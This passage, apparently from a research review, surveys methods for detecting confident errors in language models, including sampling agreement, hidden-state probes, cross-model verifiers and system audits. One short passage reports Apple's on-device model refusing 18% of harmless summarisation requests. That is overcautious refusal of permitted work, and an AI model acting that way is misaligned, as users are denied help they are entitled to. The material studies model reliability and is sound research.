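Semantic entropy has the largest drop, but much of it arises because the researchers selected errors on which all samples agreed and then scored them with a measure of disagreement. When the samples agree on every error, the AUROC of an agreement check cannot exceed 0.5. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples but used fifteen to select the errors.

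The low scores for semantic entropy therefore confirm a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues already stated. The drops for the other signals are more informative. Selection also affects token probability to some extent, because an answer that a model repeats 16 times usually has a high probability. P(True) is less closely linked to repetition, since a model could give the same answer every time and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked whether it is correct. Its drop of 0.09 to 0.15 is evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect by other means too. But its scores are mostly well above chance, so self-assessment can still partly detect many errors that repeated sampling misses.

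Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models, five from the Qwen 2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If the pattern holds, a larger model can be both more accurate and harder to check. For example, if a small model makes 400 errors and a large one makes 200, and 100 are self-consistent in each case, the share that no agreement check can catch rises from 25% to 50%.

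The number of repeated errors could stay stable even if the errors themselves change, because a larger model may correct some of them while beginning to repeat other wrong answers that used to vary. Mistakes in the answer key could also keep the number stable, because a model that consistently gives the true answer would be marked wrong every time, whatever its size. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic gradings by hand and disagreed with one, but such a check may not reveal mistakes in the answer key.

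A comparison of models by Tan and colleagues suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main explanation for self-consistent errors. When Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. If the answer key were wrong, two models that both answered correctly would be marked wrong for the same answer. The low overlap also led Tan and colleagues to build a detector that uses a second model's hidden states.

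### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A self-consistent error may come from false information the model learned in training, or from a failure to use correct information it has. Simhi and colleagues isolated the second kind in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which is based on real Google searches.

They first tested which questions each model could answer correctly. They asked each question in a standard format, after three worked examples, and collected one default answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They kept a question only if the model consistently gave the reference answer.

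They then asked the same questions inside two different prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test. Bob is the weaker student and needs only a pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Each prompt also included one worked example with a correct answer.

The errors they collected were new answers that no longer contained the correct one. Because a correct answer can take a slightly different form, they removed synonyms, near-identical spellings and other doubtful cases, which made up between 10% and 45% of the candidates.

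The last step was to decide which of the remaining errors were certain. The researchers measured certainty by first-token probability, by the gap between the top two candidates and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that put the fewest answers on the wrong side:

T* = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

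They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this calculation, which made the threshold stricter. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 leaves 20 of 100 wrong answers above it and 25 of 100 right answers below it, for a total of 45 misclassified answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 leaves 45 wrong answers above it and 8 right answers below it, a total of 53, so 0.5 is better. With 1,000 right answers in the same proportions, the total is 270 at 0.5 and 125 at 0.3, so 0.3 is better. The number of errors that count as certain would then rise from 20 to 45, even though the model had not changed.

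Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. But the threshold is the level of certainty that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which may not be high. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child's prompt, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. Few operators would set a confidence check that low. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

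### Testing whether the confident errors are noise

If certainty is an imperfect signal, some errors will have high certainty by chance. To test whether chance could explain their results, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the child's prompt with those from the Alice and Bob prompt. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

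They then drew random subsets of the same sizes from all the errors under each prompt and recalculated the similarity, 10,000 times. This permutation test estimates the similarity to expect if the confident errors were an arbitrary selection. For instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, using token probability, the similarity was 36% for the confident errors and 8% for the random subsets. For two sets of 100 errors, those figures correspond to about 53 and 15 shared questions. The similarity exceeded chance for every model, question set and measure, though by less with semantic entropy. For the base Llama model on Natural Questions it was 7%, compared with 3% by chance.

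The test shows that the confident errors are stable, but not that they have a distinct cause. An answer with a high probability under one prompt is likely to have one under another prompt for the same question, whatever the reason for the error. The stability matters more than the cause for a confidence check, because rewording a question will often fail to expose the mistake.

The 10% to 40% range also covers only errors on questions the model could answer, so it leaves out sincere false beliefs, which could be a large part of the problem. In the later study *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give the reference answer in any of six attempts on 31% of the questions in TriviaQA and 64% of those in Natural Questions.

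### More natural prompts

The Alice and Bob prompt in the earlier experiment may have encouraged poor answers. *HACK* used more ordinary wording, including requests for help modelled on real conversations and an instruction to answer clearly and accurately. Human annotators rated these prompts as neutral. The models still made errors on 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly in all six attempts. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" even after a request for fully correct and factual information.

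The researchers also tested whether the models had the knowledge to answer correctly. They calculated the average difference between the internal activations for right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered. This technique, called steering, supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions that the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had always got wrong. The difference supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

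With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors made despite knowledge had certainty above the threshold. On Natural Questions, the base Mistral model wrongly answered about 9% of the questions it knew. About 42% of those errors were confident when measured by the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, so the model was confidently wrong on roughly 4% of the questions it knew. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about 1%.

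*HACK* repeated the permutation test with pairs of natural prompts, and the overlap again exceeded chance. It also proposed a score for how well a method removes confident errors. Methods based on certainty did much worse on this score than on errors in general, partly because the researchers selected the confident errors for high certainty. The same was true of semantic entropy in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

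### Whether larger models err more consistently

The finding that repeated errors do not decline with size seems to conflict with a study of bias and variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the model's error into bias and variance. They call the share of the total that comes from variance error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

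A value of 0 means that all of the error is consistent, and 1 means that all of it comes from scatter. They calculated it with three measures of error, which gave similar results. The squared-error version is the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose a question has four options and the model picks the right one 40% of the time:

| Distribution of answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
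|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% right, 60% on one wrong option | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 40% right, 20% on each wrong option | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The model is wrong equally often in both rows, but its errors are less consistent in the second.

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so they used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence, meaning their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

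On the easy questions, this result agrees with Tan and colleagues on how the mix of errors changes. SciQ and TriviaQA ask mostly for short facts, so they are probably closer to the easy end of the difficulty range. Tan and colleagues did not separate their questions by difficulty, so their results do not contradict the opposite trend on hard questions.

Findings on the total amount of consistent error are harder to reconcile. In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues write that both bias and variance fall as models grow, whereas Tan and colleagues found no fall in the number of self-consistent errors. Both can be true because bias also includes errors that a model makes often but not always. Suppose a small model has two possible answers to each of 100 questions and gives the wrong one 80% of the time. Its total squared bias is 100 × 2 × 0.8² = 128, but if it answers each question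 15 times independently, all 15 answers will be wrong on only about 4 questions. A larger model that answers 90 questions correctly and is always wrong on the other 10 has a total squared bias of 20, but all 15 answers will be wrong on 10 questions. The larger model therefore has less than a fifth of the squared bias but more than twice as many errors that repeated sampling cannot detect.

The experiments also differ in their sampling, models and answer formats. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, which adds variance, while Tan and colleagues changed only the random draw. The Qwen3 models reasoned before answering multiple-choice questions, and the older Qwen 2.5 and Llama models gave free-text answers. Only an experiment that applied both measures to the same answers could show how much these differences matter.

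### The effect of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was more clearly related to the length of reasoning than to model size. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Question difficulty could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. For each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they split each model's responses at the median length. The longer responses had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were similarly accurate.

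This is encouraging for checks based on repeated sampling, which rely on wrong answers varying. But right answers must also vary less than wrong ones, and error-incoherence does not measure that. The comparison also does not show that extra reasoning caused the variation, since a model may reason for longer when it has started with an unpromising approach. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget through the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

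They also averaged the answer probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias did not change, just as averaging more readings does not correct a faulty thermometer.

A model's stated confidence can become less accurate after it reasons. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before they attempted a problem, how likely they were to solve it. After they had reasoned and answered, Kale asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Both confidence figures refer to the same answer, so any change in calibration comes from the confidence, not the accuracy of the answers.

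| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

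Reasoning helped in most cases. On mathematics, Claude's confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones before reasoning, and fairly useful after it. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's calibration clearly worsened. Its AUROC also fell, but the confidence intervals overlap. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty. The experiment compared confidence before and after an attempt but did not vary the length of reasoning, so it cannot show that longer reasoning does more harm. Kale also limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

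### From small open models to frontier models

The percentages from Tan and colleagues and Simhi and colleagues come from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters that answered without extended reasoning, so the figures are not estimates for the frontier models of 2026. A stronger model knows more of the answers, and its mistakes may fall on different questions. Experiments on newer models support the more limited conclusion that these models still make confident errors and that their stated confidence is only a partial guide to which answers are wrong.

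Stated confidence is often almost constant. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, collected answers to up to 1,500 MMLU questions from each of 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median model gave at least 90% confidence on 91% of the questions. A check with a 50% confidence threshold would accept nearly every error from most of the models.

Small differences in confidence near the top of the scale still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.697 across models and ranged from 0.498 to 0.806. The lowest score was for Gemma 3 1B, a small model that gave exactly 100% on 96% of questions. For most of the others, a threshold between 90% and 95% separated right from wrong better than chance, though sometimes only barely. The midpoint of the scale has little practical meaning, so an operator would have to set the threshold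 from each model's own answers.

How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Cacioli let 20 of the models keep or withdraw each answer on a different test. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, so its decisions were almost useless for finding errors, yet the percentages it gave on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.765. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its MMLU percentages had an AUROC of 0.769. Two comparisons between reasoning models and related models without extended reasoning had opposite results. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew far more correct answers than DeepSeek V3.2, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B kept 96% of its wrong answers, compared with 73% for the ordinary version. Two pairs are too few to show what reasoning does in general, and the Qwen reasoning model made only 27 errors.

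Confidence was also high on fabricated answers in Kale's experiment. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type, and stated confidence was highest on those with invented facts, averaging 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. But the annotators counted an answer as this type only if the model stated the invented fact confidently, so the result is partly circular.

Kale's questions about local news avoid that problem. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about regional events from before the models' training cut-offs. Confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the standard trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi changed calibration only modestly, so language alone is unlikely to explain the weak results. Unfamiliar facts are a plausible cause, but the local questions also differed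 from the translated ones in other ways.

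## Experiments that look inside the model or consult a second one

Probes of a model's hidden states and checks by a second model expose many errors that stated confidence and repeated sampling miss. When a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, its hidden states might still differ from those behind a right answer, or a second model might assign the answer a low probability. But even a detector by Tan and colleagues that draws on a second model did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

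### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers record a model's hidden state, typically several thousand numbers, at one token and one layer, a layer being one of the successive stages of computation in the network. They then fit a classifier that predicts a label, such as right or wrong, from those numbers. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the hidden state with each number standardised, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on data held back from training.

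A probe has thousands of weights, so it can exploit any difference between the groups of right and wrong answers. Suppose a test mixes easy questions about older events with questions about 2025, after the model's training data ended. Most wrong answers will follow questions that mention 2025, so a probe can score well just by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends controlling for this by adding obscure questions about older events, which the model also gets wrong, and by training a separate classifier on features of the question text, such as year, subject and length. Only the probe's margin over that classifier is evidence about the model's internal state.

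Testing a probe on a different dataset is a further safeguard, because a pattern peculiar to science exams will not help with trivia. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for truthfulness transferred poorly between datasets. The loss was moderate in Tan and colleagues' experiments. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC over eight tests was 0.81 for probes trained on the same question set and 0.75 for probes trained on the other. Real users ask questions unlike those in any training set, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance in use.

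### Wrong steps that the output does not reveal

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe can detect a mistake when the model's output gives no sign of it. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, placed in the conversation as if the model had written it. The wrong answers were off by one, ten times too large, or the result of using the wrong operation, unit or percentage. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then continued from the wrong step. One of them was tested both with and without extended reasoning.

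The table gives AUROCs for telling corrupted runs from clean ones and for predicting which corrupted runs will end in failure.

| Model | Corrupted step: probe | Corrupted step: best token-probability signal | Final failure: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
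| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probes detected the corruption almost perfectly, while the best token-probability signals ranged from slightly to moderately better than chance. The wording of the answers did not help detect it. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 runs. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave values at the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

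The probes may succeed partly by detecting features of the wrong numbers themselves, such as the extra digit that a number ten times too large often has. A probe given only the average of the tokens' initial representations, before the network had related any token to another, had an AUROC of about 0.91. But such features are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers trained a probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC never fell below 0.91, even for answers that were off by one.

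The last column shows that detecting a corrupted step is different from predicting a wrong answer. The probe gave high scores to nearly all corrupted runs, which left little variation for ranking them. The result is also hard to interpret because a run counted as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. Without extended reasoning, the models solved 23% to 31% of the clean versions. When a model got both versions wrong, its corrupted run was counted with the right answers.

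An alarm from such a probe is also hard to act on. In one test, Qwen 2.5 3B redid the suspect step whenever the probe raised an alarm. Over 65 runs, this corrected 21 wrong final answers and made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one that the probe scored as least suspicious corrected four answers and made one wrong. Across the models, redoing the step cut the share of runs with an alarm from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not improve to match. The corrupted step was therefore probably not the main reason for the wrong answers.

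### Errors the model flags and errors it accepts

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied mistakes that a model made without interference. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. The researchers then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Used as a confidence check, this self-verification would therefore miss most of the errors, though more than four-fifths of the roughly 680 answers it flagged would be wrong.

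The researchers recorded the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request to verify it. They trained a linear probe on these states to predict the model's later yes-or-no verdict. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those the model would flag from those it would accept, with an AUROC of 0.892 in one analysis and 0.958 in another. On the same task, stated confidence reached 0.70 to 0.74, and token probability was close to chance.

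A classifier that used only the wording and length of the questions and answers predicted the verdicts little better than chance, so the probe was not relying on those features alone. But the probe did not transfer reliably between tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on that test. Transfer in the other direction was much better, with the probe trained on the sentence test reaching 0.934 on trivia.

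The model also appears to use the information at the line break. When the researchers replaced the answer with uninformative averages, the model lost almost all its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at certain later positions recovered nothing, although probes could predict the verdict there too. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

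The high AUROC is weak evidence that the probe can find errors the model never detects. The probe learned to predict the model's verdict, and its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of that verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. An accepted error gets the same verdict as a right answer, so it will usually get a similar score. The probe therefore reveals the model's doubts early but usually misses errors the model does not doubt. *Not One Belief* describes a related finding from an earlier study by Kumaran, in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

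Some accepted errors did show signs of doubt. When asked for a second answer, the model changed 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. A probe at the line break predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the model's outward signals. The wrong answers it accepted and kept make up about half of all its errors. Detecting those would require a signal that separates accepted wrong answers from accepted right ones, and a probe trained on the model's verdicts has no examples of that difference to learn from.

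### Where internal signals fail

Token probability is a simpler internal signal than a probe, but it can also fail when it is most needed. In Ferdous's photograph experiment, it far outperformed stated confidence on low-resolution images. In severe darkness, however, its AUROC fell to 0.62, with a 95% interval that included chance, while stated confidence did no worse, at 0.68. Token probability also dropped to near chance in a second small model, SmolVLM.

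Probes fail less abruptly. Tan and colleagues' probes lost accuracy on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance, so the hidden states still contained some sign of the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation, finding that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned and do not directly encode whether the answer is true. A fabricated answer with no connection to the question stands out, but if a model names a country's largest city as its capital, the answer may come from the same process of recall as a correct one. Such errors were more common on widely known topics, where users may be less inclined to check.

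### Consulting a second model

A second model can help if it did not learn the same false association. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers on a set of 1,929 questions but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because Gemma's own errors were on questions it could not answer, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question in the set. Still, the result is consistent with a model being a worse judge of its own mistakes than of another's.

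Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe on this idea. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the verifier's hidden state. One probe scores the first model's state and another scores the verifier's, and the final error score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

Here s_M is the score from the first model's probe, s_V is the score from the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose on separate validation data. With λ at 0.85, an answer that scores 0.2 on the first probe and 0.8 on the second gets a combined score of 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.71. The verifier generates no text, so the method takes much less computation than drawing more samples.

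They tried four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The best combination raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, reducing the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order by almost a third. Most of this gain came from replacing the small model's hidden states with those of a much larger one, since the 70B verifier reached 0.874 by itself. The small verifiers are better evidence that two models complement each other, because Llama 3.2 3B alone did slightly worse than Qwen's own probe, but the combination did better than either.

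A verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors across the eight tests from 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained on one set and tested on the other. Inconsistent errors remained easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.94 when training and testing used the same set.

Outsiders cannot apply probes to closed commercial models, but repeated sampling shows that these models also repeat wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on difficult science questions, with ten samples for each. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of the ten samples agreed, but the majority answer was right on only 58% of all 48 questions. These figures imply that at least eight samples agreed on a wrong answer for at least 14 questions.

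A second model can still check such answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the answer is under the second model, or how uncertain that model is when processing it. The check takes a single pass and requires no training on right and wrong answers. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and mathematics, this signal outperformed measures of the first model's own uncertainty.

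### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 14B and those of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that a second model will seldom repeat the first one's mistakes. Two larger studies seem to suggest otherwise.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of which company made them.

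Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions and adjusted it for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher κ, so their mistakes were more alike.

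The same results can look quite different on these measures. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. On 6 of those 10, they pick the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 6/10 | 60% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 6/20 | 30% |
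| κ, with full probability on the chosen option | (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |

The 9.6% figure is a stricter version of the middle row, because both models must also repeat the error in every sample. Its denominator is all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answers correctly, which Kim and colleagues exclude. Suppose Qwen is consistently wrong on 100 questions, and Llama answers 70 of them correctly, varies on 14 and is consistently wrong on 16, giving the same answer as Qwen on 10. The overlap is then 10%, but the two models agree on 63% of the questions that both consistently get wrong. A low figure from one study and a high figure from the other can therefore both be true.

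The most useful measure for a check that compares two models' answers is the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats, because the check misses those errors. A share of 9.6% would be very good, but it comes from a single pair of models, one five times the size of the other, on short free-text answers. The trend towards more similar mistakes suggests that two strong models may share a larger proportion of their errors, though they could still share fewer errors in total. For example, two models that are 70% accurate and share 30% of their errors have 9 errors in common per 100 questions, while two that are 90% accurate and share 60% have 6.

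Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend, but shared errors do have practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same answer.

A second model of a different kind can still make many of the same errors. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, compared Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost, a decision-tree method they trained on hospital records. Both predicted whether 300 patients would develop acute kidney injury. XGBoost was wrong on 46% of the patients that Qwen got wrong, compared with about 18% if their errors had been independent. Even so, a classifier built mainly on differences between the two models predicted Qwen's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence.

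### The labels used for training and testing

Most of these detectors, like the probes of Tan and colleagues, need an answer key for training. Dasula and colleagues trained their classifier on patients with known outcomes. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk could label runs as clean or corrupted only because they had calculated the correct result of every step. Kumaran and colleagues trained their main probe on the model's own verdicts, which required no key, but they needed one to find out which accepted answers were wrong. Computing a verifier's surprise also requires no labels, but validating it requires known answers. None of these methods carries over directly to normative judgements, which have no answer key.

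A probe also learns any mistakes in its labels. If the answer key marks a common misconception as correct, the probe learns to give that misconception a low error score, and a test scored with the same key will count this as a success.

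## Audits of complete systems

Developers who build on a commercial model can rarely read its hidden states, and their users see only the finished answer. Audits test the whole system from the outside, including parts around the model such as document search. Three audits from 2026 cover a small model that runs on phones and laptops, a question-answering system that looks up documents, and six frontier models that search through files.

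### Apple's on-device model

Pandey and colleagues tested the general model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to outside developers. Apple's published results are for specialised versions that developers cannot use. Apps often show the model's output directly to users, with no server-side moderation and no stronger model to fall back on.

On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, so it was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The ECE was 0.70, which implies that about 29% of the answers were right, since the confidence hardly varied.

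The researchers also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. The model invented answers to 69% of them with at least 80% confidence, compared with 7% to 26% for three open models of similar size. But it was too cautious with harmless requests to summarise a text, refusing 18% of 310, while the other models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting left the refusals almost unchanged. Making the model more cautious overall would probably reduce the invented answers but increase the refusals.

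A user might still hope to notice something odd about a wrong answer. To test this, Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features that a reader can see, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and the stated confidence itself. They compared right and wrong answers on each feature using Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random right answer has the higher value minus the chance that it has the lower one. This converts directly to the measure used elsewhere:

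AUROC = (1 + δ) / 2

The largest difference in either direction was 0.052, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.526. A classifier that combined all 15 features reached 0.548.

The researchers call this result equivalent to chance, meaning that it is reliably below 0.60, the lowest value they thought would be useful in a filter. Its 95% interval runs from 0.525 to 0.571, so the features contain some information, but too little to act on. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.542 on the same test, which does not quite support the researchers' claim that the model's errors are harder to spot than those of any comparable model.

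### What five samples recovered

The errors were much easier to find by asking the same question several times. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and had the system abstain when disagreement among them exceeded a threshold set on separate questions. On 76 questions with a false premise, confident inventions fell from 57 (75%) to 2 (3%). This fits the theory that a model's guesses vary when it has no information, because it could not have learned one consistent answer from its training text about something that does not exist.

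On 103 ordinary factual questions, accuracy rose from 43% of all answers to 83% of accepted answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 44 | 59 | 103 |
| Accepted | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Withheld | 20 | 54 | 74 |

All 59 wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, so a confidence check at that level would have caught none of them. Sampling caught 54, so most of these errors were calibration-blind relative to stated confidence but not relative to agreement between samples. The other five passed both checks and made up 17% of the 29 accepted answers. With so few accepted answers, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%.

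The check also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers and required five times as much computation, which on a phone drains the battery and delays the answer. Signals that need less computation did not work as well. Response length had an AUROC of 0.68 on mathematics problems and only 0.51 on trivia, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for agreement.

The audit has weaknesses that make its exact rates less reliable. The researchers did not record which build of the model or operating system they used, so nobody can repeat the test on the same version. They standardised the text of factual answers and then marked them by exact match with the answer key, which can count a right answer in an unexpected form as wrong. Such mistakes would lower the measured accuracy and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

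### How a fixed source makes every sample agree

Resampling works poorly when the error comes from outside the model. In standard document retrieval, a program splits a collection into passages and converts each passage and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds the passages with embeddings closest to the question's to the model's prompt.

Julka compared this design with one that first turns the passages into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities joined by relations. The graph version looks for the entities named in the question, follows their links and retrieves the passages attached to them. If that fails, it uses ordinary search. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and answered each question five times. The questions came from six sets, two on medicine and four on general knowledge.

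Each sample runs the search again, so five samples could draw on five different sources. But if the search nearly always returns the same bundle of passages, almost every sample will be affected by the same faults. Suppose the search returns one misleading bundle 98% of the time, and the model draws the same wrong conclusion from it 99% of the time. Each sample then has at least a 97% chance (0.98 × 0.99) of reaching that conclusion. Five samples will all reach it at least 86% of the time, and twenty samples at least 55%. Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. It can also occur when the search keeps returning nothing and the model answers from memory.

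The Osireion question went wrong in this way. Seti I, the correct answer, built the temple in front of the monument, but his successor Ramesses II completed that temple and built his own nearby, so the two names often occur together. The graph search selected Ramesses II and collected the material linked to him. All five samples then gave his name as the answer, and ordinary passage search led to the same mistake.

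The samples agreed perfectly, so a check based on sampling found no problem. A second check measured how well the graph connects the question to the answer, on a scale from 0 for strong support to 1 for none. The score was 0.44, below the warning level of 0.5, because the graph contains a path from the Osireion to Ramesses II, although that path represents the wrong relation.

The third check compared the answer with the text of the retrieved passages. A small language model labels each of the K passages as supporting the answer, contradicting it or neither, and the score is

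evidence risk = ½ × (1 − (supporting − contradicting) / K)

Passages that are all neutral give a value of 0.5. Here the value is 1, the maximum, because the system's answer contradicted every passage it had retrieved.

This check fails when the passages support the wrong answer. In another example, the system had to name the country that skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, a football tournament. It answered Estonia in every sample, but the answer key lists Belarus. The passages and the graph both appeared to support Estonia, so all the checks rated the answer low risk.

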